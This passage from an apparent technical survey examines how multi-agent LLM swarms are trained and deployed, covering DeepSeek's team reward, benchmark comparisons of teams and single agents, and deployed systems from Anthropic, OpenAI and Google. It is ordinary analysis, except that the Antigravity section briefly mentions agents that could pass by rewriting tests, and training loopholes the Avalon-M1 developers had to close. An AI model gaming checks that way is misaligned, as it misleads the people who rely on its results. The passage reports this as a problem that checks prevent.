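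### DeepSeek's Agent Team

In September 2026, DeepSeek described a different kind of team in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The model's main network has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes. In Agent Team mode, a lead agent creates teammates that stay available after finishing a task. A teammate can start with only its assignment or with a copy of the lead agent's history so far. A copy saves the lead agent from explaining what it has already learned, but takes up more of the teammate's context.

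The agents share one copy of the code, so each sees the others' edits immediately. They communicate through a mailbox, which delivers messages between steps and wakes teammates that have stopped. A shared task board lists each task's owner, its dependencies and the files an agent expects to change. Only the lead agent can interrupt a teammate. It also reviews and tests the combined work before giving the final answer.

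The team's reward in reinforcement learning combines three things:

- the team's performance on the task
- a collaboration bonus for delegating and communicating
- a penalty for derived latency, an estimate of how long the team took.

Derived latency is similar to Avalon-M1's modelled time. It is the length of the critical path, calculated from token counts and measured tool times. Suppose one teammate takes 180 seconds to write and test a function. Another finishes its other work in 60 seconds, waits for a message about that function and then needs 20 seconds more. The lead agent then takes 30 seconds to review everything, so the critical path is 180 + 20 + 30 = 230 seconds. If the second teammate didn't need the message, it would be 210 seconds. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary waiting. Critical steps can't do this because Kimi's subagents don't wait for one another's messages.

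The penalty rewards a team for finishing sooner, whereas Avalon-M1's time cap rewards only what the team achieves before the cap. The penalty also works against the collaboration bonus, because messages earn the bonus but can make agents wait. DeepSeek doesn't give the weights that determine the balance between the two, or say whether the bonus disappears during training, as Moonshot's bonuses do. A permanent bonus could teach agents to send unnecessary messages.

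DeepSeek also doesn't say which agents it updates. The bonus for communication would make most sense if the teammates learned too, since they send many of the messages. But DeepSeek could calculate the same reward and train only on the lead agent's tokens. If all the agents ran on the current weights, this training would still change the teammates, but it wouldn't reinforce anything they had written. So DeepSeek clearly uses a team reward, but its description doesn't confirm that it trains the system end to end.

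### Results under a deadline

DeepSeek tested teams and single agents on programming tasks with a deadline for each attempt. It used 172 ProgramBench tasks on which the reference solution passes at least 95% of the hidden tests. The score is the share of attempts that also pass at least 95%. DeepSeek also used FrontierSWE v2, a set of long software projects. It ran the public tasks that don't need a graphics processor and averaged the scores of five attempts.

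| Test | Deadline | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The team did better at every deadline. On ProgramBench, its lead grew from about four attempts out of 516 after one hour to about 50 after eight hours. The team's score peaked at eight hours, although the longest deadline was 12 hours.

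DeepSeek calls these results preliminary because it compared the best team setup it had observed with the best single-agent baseline available. Choosing the best-scoring of several setups tends to exaggerate how good that setup is. For example, if DeepSeek had tried four setups that each succeed 25% of the time, the best would appear to succeed about 27% of the time by luck alone. Choosing the best baseline partly offsets this. The effect is probably too small to explain a lead of nearly ten points, but it could easily explain the lead after one hour.

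More importantly, DeepSeek did not report how the same team performed before training, so a good harness alone might have produced much of the gain. DeepSeek also didn't compare the team with a single agent given the same number of tokens. For Avalon-M1, that comparison removed about nine tenths of the gain. The omission matters less to a user with a fixed deadline, because a single agent would take longer to write as many tokens. The results support using a team when time is short, but they don't show that the team reward improved the team's performance.

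### What the companies leave out

Moonshot and DeepSeek don't report how much compute they used to train their swarms. *Kimi K2.5* mentions software that can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, but doesn't report how much of that capacity the swarm needed. Zhang considered K2.5 the best-documented industrial example as of May 2026, but still judged that outsiders couldn't reproduce the training from the published details.

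Neither company reports an ablation of its multi-agent training, meaning a test that removes or changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Moonshot published one for another part of K2.5, comparing three mixtures of images and text with the same total number of tokens. But it did not publish a comparison of frozen and trained subagents, so it is unclear whether it tried joint training and failed or avoided it as a precaution. A failed attempt would be evidence of a real obstacle for large models. If Moonshot was being cautious, one successful experiment might change its approach.

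The reports also leave out most failed attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes two ways of scheduling rollouts that didn't work, one because it made training metrics swing widely and the other because slow rollouts held everything up. It mentions no failures in training teams of agents, although a preliminary project probably had some. Companies have little reason to publish methods they gave up on, so their reports probably make swarm training look easier than it is.

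### What freezing saves and gives up

Freezing the subagents simplifies training more than it speeds it up. The subagents still have to work in every attempt, and in WideSeek-R1 the attempts took nearly 90% of the training time. Skipping the subagents' updates could save only part of the remaining time. Moonshot can save more by using small subagents early on. Freezing also makes problems easier to diagnose, because if the swarm gets worse, only the lead agent has changed.

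Frozen subagents can still improve between training runs, because Moonshot can train the model to search better by itself and then use the new version for the subagents. *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, so the finished model may serve as both lead agent and subagents. In that case, training the lead agent would also change the subagents. If that training had made the model worse at searching, the problem would not have shown up during training, because the frozen subagents were using old checkpoints.

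Subagents trained individually cannot learn habits that are useful only in a team. The Kenya subagent might learn to find better evidence, but its training would not teach it how much detail the lead agent needs or which doubts to mention. WideSeek-R1 offers some indirect evidence of this limitation.

The loss is probably small in Kimi's swarm, where a subagent sends one report and the lead agent can specify in its brief what the report should contain. It would be larger in DeepSeek's teams. When a teammate changes a shared function, it has to decide whether to warn the others, and the lead agent cannot foresee every such case. Developers therefore have more reason to train all the agents when the agents share files and message one another.

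### What would make a laboratory stop freezing

A laboratory has little reason to train the subagents until they cause most of the remaining failures. It could check this by giving the lead agent stronger subagents. If the results improve a lot, the original subagents were limiting the swarm's performance. The easiest remedy is then to train subagents individually, which laboratories already know how to do. Joint training becomes attractive only if good individual agents still fail as a team, for example by duplicating work or leaving out information that others need.

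Moonshot's concern about instability also looks less serious now that Zarov and colleagues have trained Avalon-M1 without freezing any agents. However, K2.5 has nearly nine times as many parameters as Avalon-M1, and its swarm can have over ten times as many subagents. A cautious laboratory could alternate between training the lead agent with the subagents frozen and training the subagents with the lead agent frozen. Both would learn from the team's result, but the laboratory would still have to decide how much credit each subagent should get.

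DeepSeek already has much of the software that joint training requires. Its system can pause an attempt at any token, update the model and continue from the same point. It limits how much of the training data comes from older versions of the model and ignores tokens that are too old, whereas Avalon-M1's developers set no age limit. It can also discard short attempts, which finish early and would otherwise dominate the first batches. Teams that finish quickly would cause the same bias, so joint training would need a similar correction.

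Some products will need a lead agent that can work with subagents the developer cannot train. K2.6 has an experimental feature called Claw Groups, in which the lead agent coordinates users' own agents, which can run on any model. Joint training could make a lead agent too dependent on how the subagents it trained with behave. Training it with many different frozen subagents may prepare it better for these products, even if joint training becomes inexpensive and stable.

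## Tests of teams that were prompted without joint training

Most of the team's advantage in WideSeek-R1 existed before training. A laboratory therefore has to compare a jointly trained team with the best team it could get by prompting, and with other ways of spending the same money, such as running more independent agents, letting one agent think for longer or using a better model. Several groups have made parts of this comparison with models they did not train.

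These tests isolate the effect of prompting only if the model had no earlier training in teamwork, which is hard to establish. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the open model Qwen3.8-27B and does not discuss whether its training included cooperation. The paper repeats some tests with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek did train with a team reward. Other tests used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zhang's survey found no public account of whether those companies train their coding agents to coordinate. "Prompted" thus means only that the testers added no joint training. Possible earlier team training makes little difference to a developer who builds on a released model, but it may account for some gains that seem to come from prompting.

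### Many small teams against many single agents

Wang and colleagues chose 12 tasks that a program can score, including writing fast code for graphics processors, completing computer-checked proofs and finding a source of groundwater pollution. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on one task), and only the best result counted.

A team of ten agents shared a forum and had no leader or roles. The agents were asked in their prompt to post clear successes and failures, with the exact change and score, and to check the list of titles before starting an experiment. They were free to ignore the forum.

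The budget was a number of agents, so 100 agents could work independently or as ten separate teams of ten. The table gives results for seven of the tasks. Each task has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson Formalization (proofs) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (graphics-processor code) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
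| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Active Learning (machine learning) | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (graphics-processor code) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

One team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. With 100 agents, the teams won on 10 of 12 and scored 27% higher on average. Much of that average gain came from the proof task, where the teams scored nearly three times as high. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was 12%, and two of the ten wins were near ties, with margins under 2%. The teams' clearest loss was on Kimi-Linear Decode, where almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

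The budgets match in agents and hours, but not in tokens. Depending on the task, team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents. Each task had only ten or eleven teams, so the last column depends heavily on one or two good runs.

### Why the average and the spread both matter

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

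expected best of n attempts = μ + σ × a(n)

where a(n) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore adds only 0.97σ. If teams and single agents have the same spread, ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents whenever teamwork raises the average by more than 0.97σ. In Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0, which is 2.3σ higher.

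A single team needs a larger gain because it gets only one attempt. It must raise the average by 1.54σ to match the best of ten agents. This helps explain why teams did better at larger budgets. The teams' extra tokens probably matter little, since by the formula, doubling the number of independent agents from 100 to 200 would add only 0.24σ.

The model correctly predicted the winner on 9 of 12 tasks. It tended to overestimate the best score among 100 agents when failed runs widened the spread of scores or when many scores were just below a ceiling.

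Joint training can raise the average score but lower the best score by making attempts more alike, which hurts a developer who keeps only the best of several attempts. Teams' scores in Graph Node Classification had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Suppose training raised their average by 5 points but cut the standard deviation to 5. The expected best score among ten teams would fall by about 0.4 points (5 − 1.54 × 3.5 ≈ −0.4). This applies only if something can reliably pick the best attempt, so the average matters more for a research report that no program can score.

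Wang and colleagues also tested whether a single agent would do better with the extra time. In Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, but the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. For teams of two, the benefit came from having a second attempt, and communication added nothing measurable.

### Large teams and managers

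Prompted teams stopped improving as they grew. On all four tasks where very large teams were tested, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8–30%. One reason is that agents copy successful solutions. In one groundwater run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a newly found solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas through a small team, but it can also lead a hundred agents to refine the same idea. The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues ran only one or two teams of 100 per task. For those teams, the forum also listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, so the harness may have caused part of the decline.

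In some teams, one agent managed the other nine, assigning all the work, and the workers could not communicate with one another. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents at every budget. In the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

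This is roughly how Kimi's swarm is organized, except that Moonshot trains its lead agent for the job. The poor results may therefore show how much a lead agent has to learn. They may also mean that a forum suits these tasks better, because every agent is improving the same piece of work and can see from the score right away whether a change helped.

A central agent is more useful when mistakes are harder to detect. Earlier research compared five ways of organizing agents across 260 configurations. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but only 4.4-fold with central coordination. In most of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the scorer checked the results.

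### Stronger models gain less on the same tasks

In the comparison of five architectures, coordination also brought diminishing or negative returns once a single agent scored above about 45%. When a single agent succeeds more often, a team has fewer failures to correct, but its messages still use compute. The 45% figure is only a rule of thumb, since the statistical model behind it explained about half of the variation in results.

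Wang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fit this pattern. They ran about 100 single agents and ten teams on each of eight tasks.

| Result with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Teams ahead at every budget | Borden Source Inversion, KDA Chunk Forward, SwinMLP BF16 |
| Tie | Graph Node Classification, MoE Load Balance, Multiscale Cantilever |
| Single agents ahead | Carleson Formalization, by about one point |
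| Single agents ahead until both reached the maximum | Browser Exploit |

With Qwen, teams had won on all eight of these tasks at the largest budget. The results changed most on the proof task, where teamwork had nearly tripled Qwen's score but did not improve the DeepSeek model's. On SwinMLP BF16, another graphics-processor task, the teams' lead shrank from 11% with 10 agents to 2% with 100.

Two of the results should be read with caution. On MoE Load Balance, a limit on turns stopped the single agents after about eight hours, while the teams had 12 hours. On KDA Chunk Forward, one team scored 31.8, far above every other run.

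DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was trained to work in teams and Qwen, as far as is known, was not, yet teams improved DeepSeek's results on fewer tasks. This does not show that the training was useless, because DeepSeek trained its teams with a lead agent, a mailbox and a task board, and those skills may not carry over to a forum without a leader. DeepSeek's model also did better than Qwen on many of the tasks when working alone.

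Newer models show a similar pattern on software. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications, each from a written specification. A lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. The lead agent's only extra instruction was to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, combine the results and check them. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it does.

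| Model and effort | Score, alone / team | Average cost, alone / team | Median minutes, alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Sol scored 77.6% alone, so this gain also shows that 45% is not a strict limit.

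The budgets were unequal, and Sol's gain probably came more from spending than from teamwork. Its medium-effort team cost $3.07 per application. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5% at that price. If the score instead rises by the same amount each time the cost doubles, the estimate is about 85%. The team scored 84.9%, so a single agent with more effort might have done as well for the same money, though it would have taken longer. One agent running a better model, Opus, scored 91.5% at medium effort for $4.08, while Sol's maximum-effort team scored 90.4% for $8.54.

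Teams may still help strong models. At maximum effort, the Opus team failed a third fewer tests than the single agent, the same proportional reduction as Sol's team achieved at medium effort. The Opus team's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance (95% interval −1.4 to +8.3). Scores near 90% leave so little room for improvement that 50 applications are too few to tell whether the team helped.

Results on search tasks are similar. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 83.73% on BrowseComp for its best single-agent setup and 86.57% for a multi-agent system, a gain of 2.8 points. Kimi's K2.6, whose swarm probably had a trained lead agent, gained 3.1 points from nearly the same starting score. The two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and Claude may also have had some team training. Still, these results don't suggest that training the lead agent made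 a large difference to accuracy on BrowseComp.

### What training could improve besides the score

Joint training could also make teams cheaper or faster. Most of the extra spending in Vals AI's tests went on cached input, the text that the system resends to the model at every call. Each subagent had its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work so far. With Opus at maximum effort, the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. A reward that penalizes token use, like the one in *s³*, would favor teams that share less text or create fewer subagents. A penalty on cached input would target this cost more directly.

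The two models also organized their teams differently. Sol's lead agent usually divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent first wrote down how the parts should fit together, then used builders and testers in successive waves. At maximum effort, its team took 2.3 times as long as a single agent. DeepSeek's penalty for long critical paths is meant to discourage this kind of waiting. A developer could first try asking for fewer waves in the prompt, which takes almost no effort. Training would be more useful if the right number of waves varies by application in ways that written rules cannot capture.

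### Which failures training could correct

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in over 1,600 recorded runs of early prompted teams into fourteen types. Wang and colleagues cite this work for the conclusion that poor system design and weak checking cause many of the failures. Zarov and colleagues cite it for communication overhead, duplicated work and failures to coordinate. The models in those runs are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current teams. The types are still useful because they call for different remedies.

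A better harness can often fix poor design. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that files became bloated when its agents worked as a swarm, so it gave agents a way to flag such files. The harness then blocks new changes to a flagged file while a separate agent splits it. Cursor's agents also avoided changing core code even when it needed changing. Cursor attributes this habit to earlier work in existing codebases with humans involved. Joint training might remove the habit, but Cursor got around it by permitting such changes. An agent that changes core code leaves a comment explaining why, and agents whose work breaks can read the comment and adapt.

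Some failures come from missing information, which training may not supply. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) placed more than 100,000 artificial tools in networks of agents. Each tool in use belonged to one agent, only that agent could run it, and no agent had a list of which agents owned which tools. Agents could contact only their neighbours, so an agent that needed a distant tool had to pass its request through others.

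Cheng and colleagues found that current models did badly at this and that standard reinforcement learning did not reliably help. Task success rose by 48.5 points over the baselines with a new harness that let agents learn about the network before the tasks began and improve their choice of neighbours with experience. The harness probably helped more than training because the location of a tool changes from one network to the next. Training can teach an agent to ask for help, but the agent still needs to remember whom to ask in each network. The result is evidence against joint training as a general remedy, though the task is unusual because in most swarms today a lead agent or a shared list already shows who is doing what.

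A better model or a better harness can improve checking. A stronger model is more likely to notice a false statement in the Bangladesh report, and a harness can require a second agent to look for one. Joint training adds something if reviewers have to learn which mistakes their teammates make, or if agents have to learn when a review is worth the delay.

The best candidates for joint training are habits that involve several agents and depend on judgement. In the groundwater task, agents could submit a guess only once every two minutes. Without being told to, most of Wang and colleagues' teams began announcing which guess they would test next, to avoid duplicating work. But the practice was unreliable. In two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, 43% of announcements reserved a new guess that the agent then tested within two minutes, while a third named a guess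 that a teammate had already tried. A team reward would favor better announcements because wasted guesses lower the score. A harness could also reject repeated guesses, but it could not easily identify the most promising new guess.

Leadership was rarer than announcements, with one agent giving most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 forum runs, all of them by small groundwater teams. In one of these runs, an agent divided up the search, settled a dispute with a single test and assigned each step to a named teammate. The others followed its plan, although one spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size, so there is no sign that this leadership made it unusually successful. Prompted agents can therefore invent an organization, but they can't tell during the run whether a different one would have worked better. Joint training provides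 that comparison by scoring many teams on the same task.

The need for joint training also depends on how the agents relate to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They have more trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Prompting may therefore be enough for swarms like Kimi's but may fall short for teams like DeepSeek's.

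### Will better models make joint training unnecessary?

One could predict from these results that better models will remove the need for joint training, because a single agent will solve more tasks alone and prompted agents will follow written rules for teamwork more reliably. In support of this, the team's advantage on the proof task disappeared, and the gains for Opus in search and software were small. Each new Kimi model alone also beat the previous model's swarm on BrowseComp.

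The opposite prediction is that better models will make joint training more valuable, because weak models coordinate too badly to benefit from a team. WideSeek-R1's small model did worse with ten subagents until it was trained. In Avalon's harness, two larger models that had not been trained in it also scored lower as teams than alone. Stronger models should also learn faster from a team reward, because they would waste fewer early attempts than the small model did in the number task.

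At equal cost, Wang and colleagues' Qwen teams beat single agents running on OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. In the proof task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team, but a developer could run eight Qwen teams for the price of five such agents. The best of the eight teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the best of the five agents. A stronger model is therefore not always the cheaper way to get a better result, at least when a program can pick the best attempt. The comparison did not include teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents, so it does not show whether the stronger model would also gain from teamwork.

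The evidence for the first prediction is more direct, but it comes from giving better models the same tasks. Developers also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent again fails most of the time. The 45% rule is about an agent's score on a task, not the strength of its model, so under the rule a strong model could still gain a lot from teamwork on hard tasks. DeepSeek's model still benefited from teams in the groundwater task and in writing code for graphics processors.

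These tests also measure the value of teamwork rather than the value of training for it. To separate the two, researchers could give a weak and a strong model tasks that each solves alone about 30% of the time. They would then measure how much more a well-prompted team of each model improves with joint training than with the same compute spent on training single agents. If the stronger model's team gained more, improvements in models would be a reason to expect joint training sooner. If it gained less, laboratories would have to justify joint training mainly by savings in time and tokens.

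## Observed practice: how deployed swarms are built

### A research system improved by rewriting prompts

The best-known account of a deployed swarm is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. It describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web and in a user's files. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents that search in parallel, usually three to five according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. The lead agent reads their reports and either starts more subagents or writes the answer. A separate agent then adds the citations.

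Anthropic improved this system mainly by rewriting prompts because, according to Chiao's Chinese translation of the article, a prompt steers each agent. The developers ran simulations with the system's own prompts and tools and watched the agents work step by step. The summary *Multi agent research system* reports that some agents made too many searches and others stopped too early.

On an internal research test, the swarm did 90.2% better than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 40 to about 76. The single agent was Claude Opus 4, while the swarm used Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Sonnet 4 for subagents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reported. The swarm also cut research time on complex questions by up to 90%.

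Extra tokens probably explain much of the gain. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. That figure describes variation in results on a different test, not the share of the 90.2% gain that came from tokens. It is consistent with the later comparison for Avalon-M1, where extra tokens accounted for most of the team's gain.

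Willison wrote that Anthropic's description in the article had changed his mind about running several prompts in parallel. He had seen little reason to do so when one careful prompt to a strong model usually worked.

### What Anthropic now advises

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still calls agent teams experimental, and they are off by default in Claude Code. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and giving each five or six tasks. Token costs rise in proportion to the number of teammates, while the gain in speed from each added teammate shrinks. For routine work, sequential tasks or edits to a single file, Anthropic recommends one agent or ordinary subagents. Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes.

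Some of the known problems are failures of teamwork. The lead agent sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting, which resembles the serial collapse that Moonshot's training bonuses are meant to prevent. It may also declare the job finished too soon. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. Anthropic's remedy for most of these is another instruction, such as telling the lead agent to wait. A team reward could plausibly teach the same habits, since each failure lowers the team's score or delays its result. The problems suggest that Anthropic has not trained Claude heavily for this harness, but the evidence is weak because such training could have made them rarer without eliminating them.

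Another option is to coordinate the agents with a script instead of a model. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, the script runs many subagents and cross-checks their findings. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends this for large jobs such as migrating 500 files. Joint training has less to improve here, because the script handles many of the decisions that a lead agent would otherwise have to learn to make.

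### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

AI labs themselves use much larger swarms. In September 2026, OpenAI used one to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving three-dimensional fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found it about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version.

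OpenAI's researchers did much of the high-level coordination. They divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a case in which it breaks down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems and added the new solution to the agents' prompts.

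Later, the researchers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them on in new prompts, including to the group that went on to win. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The swarm therefore had human managers, who could reorganize it within days because this took only new prompts.

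OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, which Willison estimated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The agents working on that problem sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 output tokens.

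Avalon-M1 used 16 attempts for each task. With attempts of this size, a group of 16 would take about 2 trillion output tokens and cost $104 million at the same price, and it would provide feedback on only one problem. To train such a swarm jointly, a laboratory would have to use smaller teams on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's account of the run describes a system of coordinating agents that all ran on an internal model, which had been in training since August 28. It does not mention training for teamwork. The model's training could have included team tasks, or the agents could have followed written instructions using skills they had learned individually.

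Other public information does not settle whether OpenAI trained the agents jointly. In August, Sina's *OpenAI筹备发布新模型系列Astra，主打多智能体长周期任务协同* (2026) reported that OpenAI was promoting its upcoming Astra models for coordinating several agents on long tasks. Joint training could explain that ability, but so could a better harness or a model that follows instructions more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, but it concerns a less capable model than the one that solved Navier–Stokes. The run shows that a laboratory will pay millions of dollars for one result from a large swarm, but it is not by itself evidence of joint training.

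### A thousand agents with a shared database

A better harness can fix coordination failures in a swarm. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents with direction from a researcher. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which smaller statements each one depends on and which of those still need a proof.

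*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The prompt made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead had to divide the work but received no advice on how. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished.

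| Run | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 in the winning group | 88 hours | about 130 billion, all groups |
| Anthropic, Fermat, September | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion |
| Anthropic, Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion |

The two Fermat runs differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show why the second succeeded. The second team had a newer and better model, a new harness and 47 lemmas that the first had already proved. Any of these could have contributed to its success, as perhaps could team training that Anthropic has not described.

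Martin and colleagues chose this kind of database partly because Claude already knew how to use it. When a model already has a suitable skill, designing the harness around that skill usually takes fewer resources than joint training, which adapts the model to the harness.

### Google's Antigravity

Google sells this kind of organization in its coding tool Antigravity, through a command called /swarm that it began to preview in November 2026. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work. Franzen (2026) reported the preview in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. None of these features requires joint training, though the model could have had some.

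A related command, /teamwork, relies heavily on automatic checks. According to KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), several agents try solutions in parallel, and a test suite, simulator or proof checker checks which ones work. Each agent gets only the files and tools it needs. When the agents migrate a large program, they can start on a module only after everything it depends on compiles, and the result must pass the original tests, so they can't succeed by rewriting the tests. Avalon-M1's developers had to close similar loopholes in their training tasks, so a company that builds good checkers for a product also has much of what it needs to grade teams in training.

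More organization does not always help. In a forum post, *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a user of an early version complained that the team had produced about 50 Markdown files, run too many tests and made little progress. Antigravity's ordinary agents completed the same job from the same instructions. A team reward that penalized token use would discourage this kind of waste, though one complaint is not enough to establish how often it happens.

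### The engineering case for prompting

Prompts are quick to change. In *The swarm that designs itself*, Bhabra describes an open-source version of Kimi's swarm made by Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models. About 50 lines define a new kind of job, such as reviewing a program's dependencies, and Bhabra says writing them takes an afternoon. By comparison, training even WideSeek-R1's small model took about four days.

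Testing whether a new prompt is better takes longer than writing it. If a new prompt raises a team's success rate from 50% to 60%, a developer needs about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At $3.07 per run, the cost for GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team in Vals AI's tests, the comparison costs about $2,400. Many developers skip such tests and judge by a few examples, so they may keep instructions that do nothing.

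Jointly trained teams can also use prompts. Avalon-M1's lead agent writes a new job description for each subagent, so its roles are as flexible as those of a prompted team. Habits learned in training are harder to change. If a trained team always has one engineer write the program while others review it, a customer who wants a different arrangement may have to work against that habit.

Developers can also switch a prompted swarm to a better model as soon as one appears. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. Claude Code lets users choose a model for each teammate, so cheap models can do the simple tasks. However, a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next, and the developer then has to rewrite and retest it. In Vals AI's tests, Sol and Opus 5.5 organized their teams very differently under the same instructions,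 so an instruction that corrects one model's behavior could make the other perform worse.

Leading laboratories already put each new model through reinforcement learning, so they can retrain for every new model by adding team tasks to that run, which costs less than starting a separate one. The environments, graders and software also carry over from one model to the next.

Prompting makes many faults easy to trace and repair. If the Kenya subagent searches the same newspaper 20 times, the developer can read its record and edit its instructions without affecting the Rwanda subagent. Such a fault is no harder to find in a jointly trained team, which leaves the same records, but it is harder to repair because another round of training can change how every agent behaves. Some faults don't come from a single agent. If two subagents both research Kenya, the lead agent may have written vague briefs,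 or the subagents may have failed to check what the other was doing. Stricter briefs prevent this duplication but can also stop an agent from following a useful clue into another agent's area.

Another advantage is that developers can mix models from different suppliers. Bhabra's software works with any model that can call tools. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 with a choice of its own Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS. When one agent reviews another's work, a model from a different supplier may catch mistakes that the same model would repeat. But each model may need its own prompts, and not every product allows mixing. In Claude Code, all workers are Claude sessions, and other systems can take part only as tools that Claude calls.

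Running costs are harder to judge. Prompted teams can waste tokens on duplicated work, but dividing a job can also save them. For a security audit of 512 files, Bhabra projected that a single Claude Opus agent would use about 300 million tokens and cost $300, mostly because it kept resending its own history. The swarm, which ran on a cheaper model, Kimi K2.6, used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. Bhabra made the projection when the single agent had covered only about 7% of the files, and did not compare how many real flaws each system found. Clearing the single agent's context between files might have removed much of the difference in cost.

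### Developers who can train and developers who cannot

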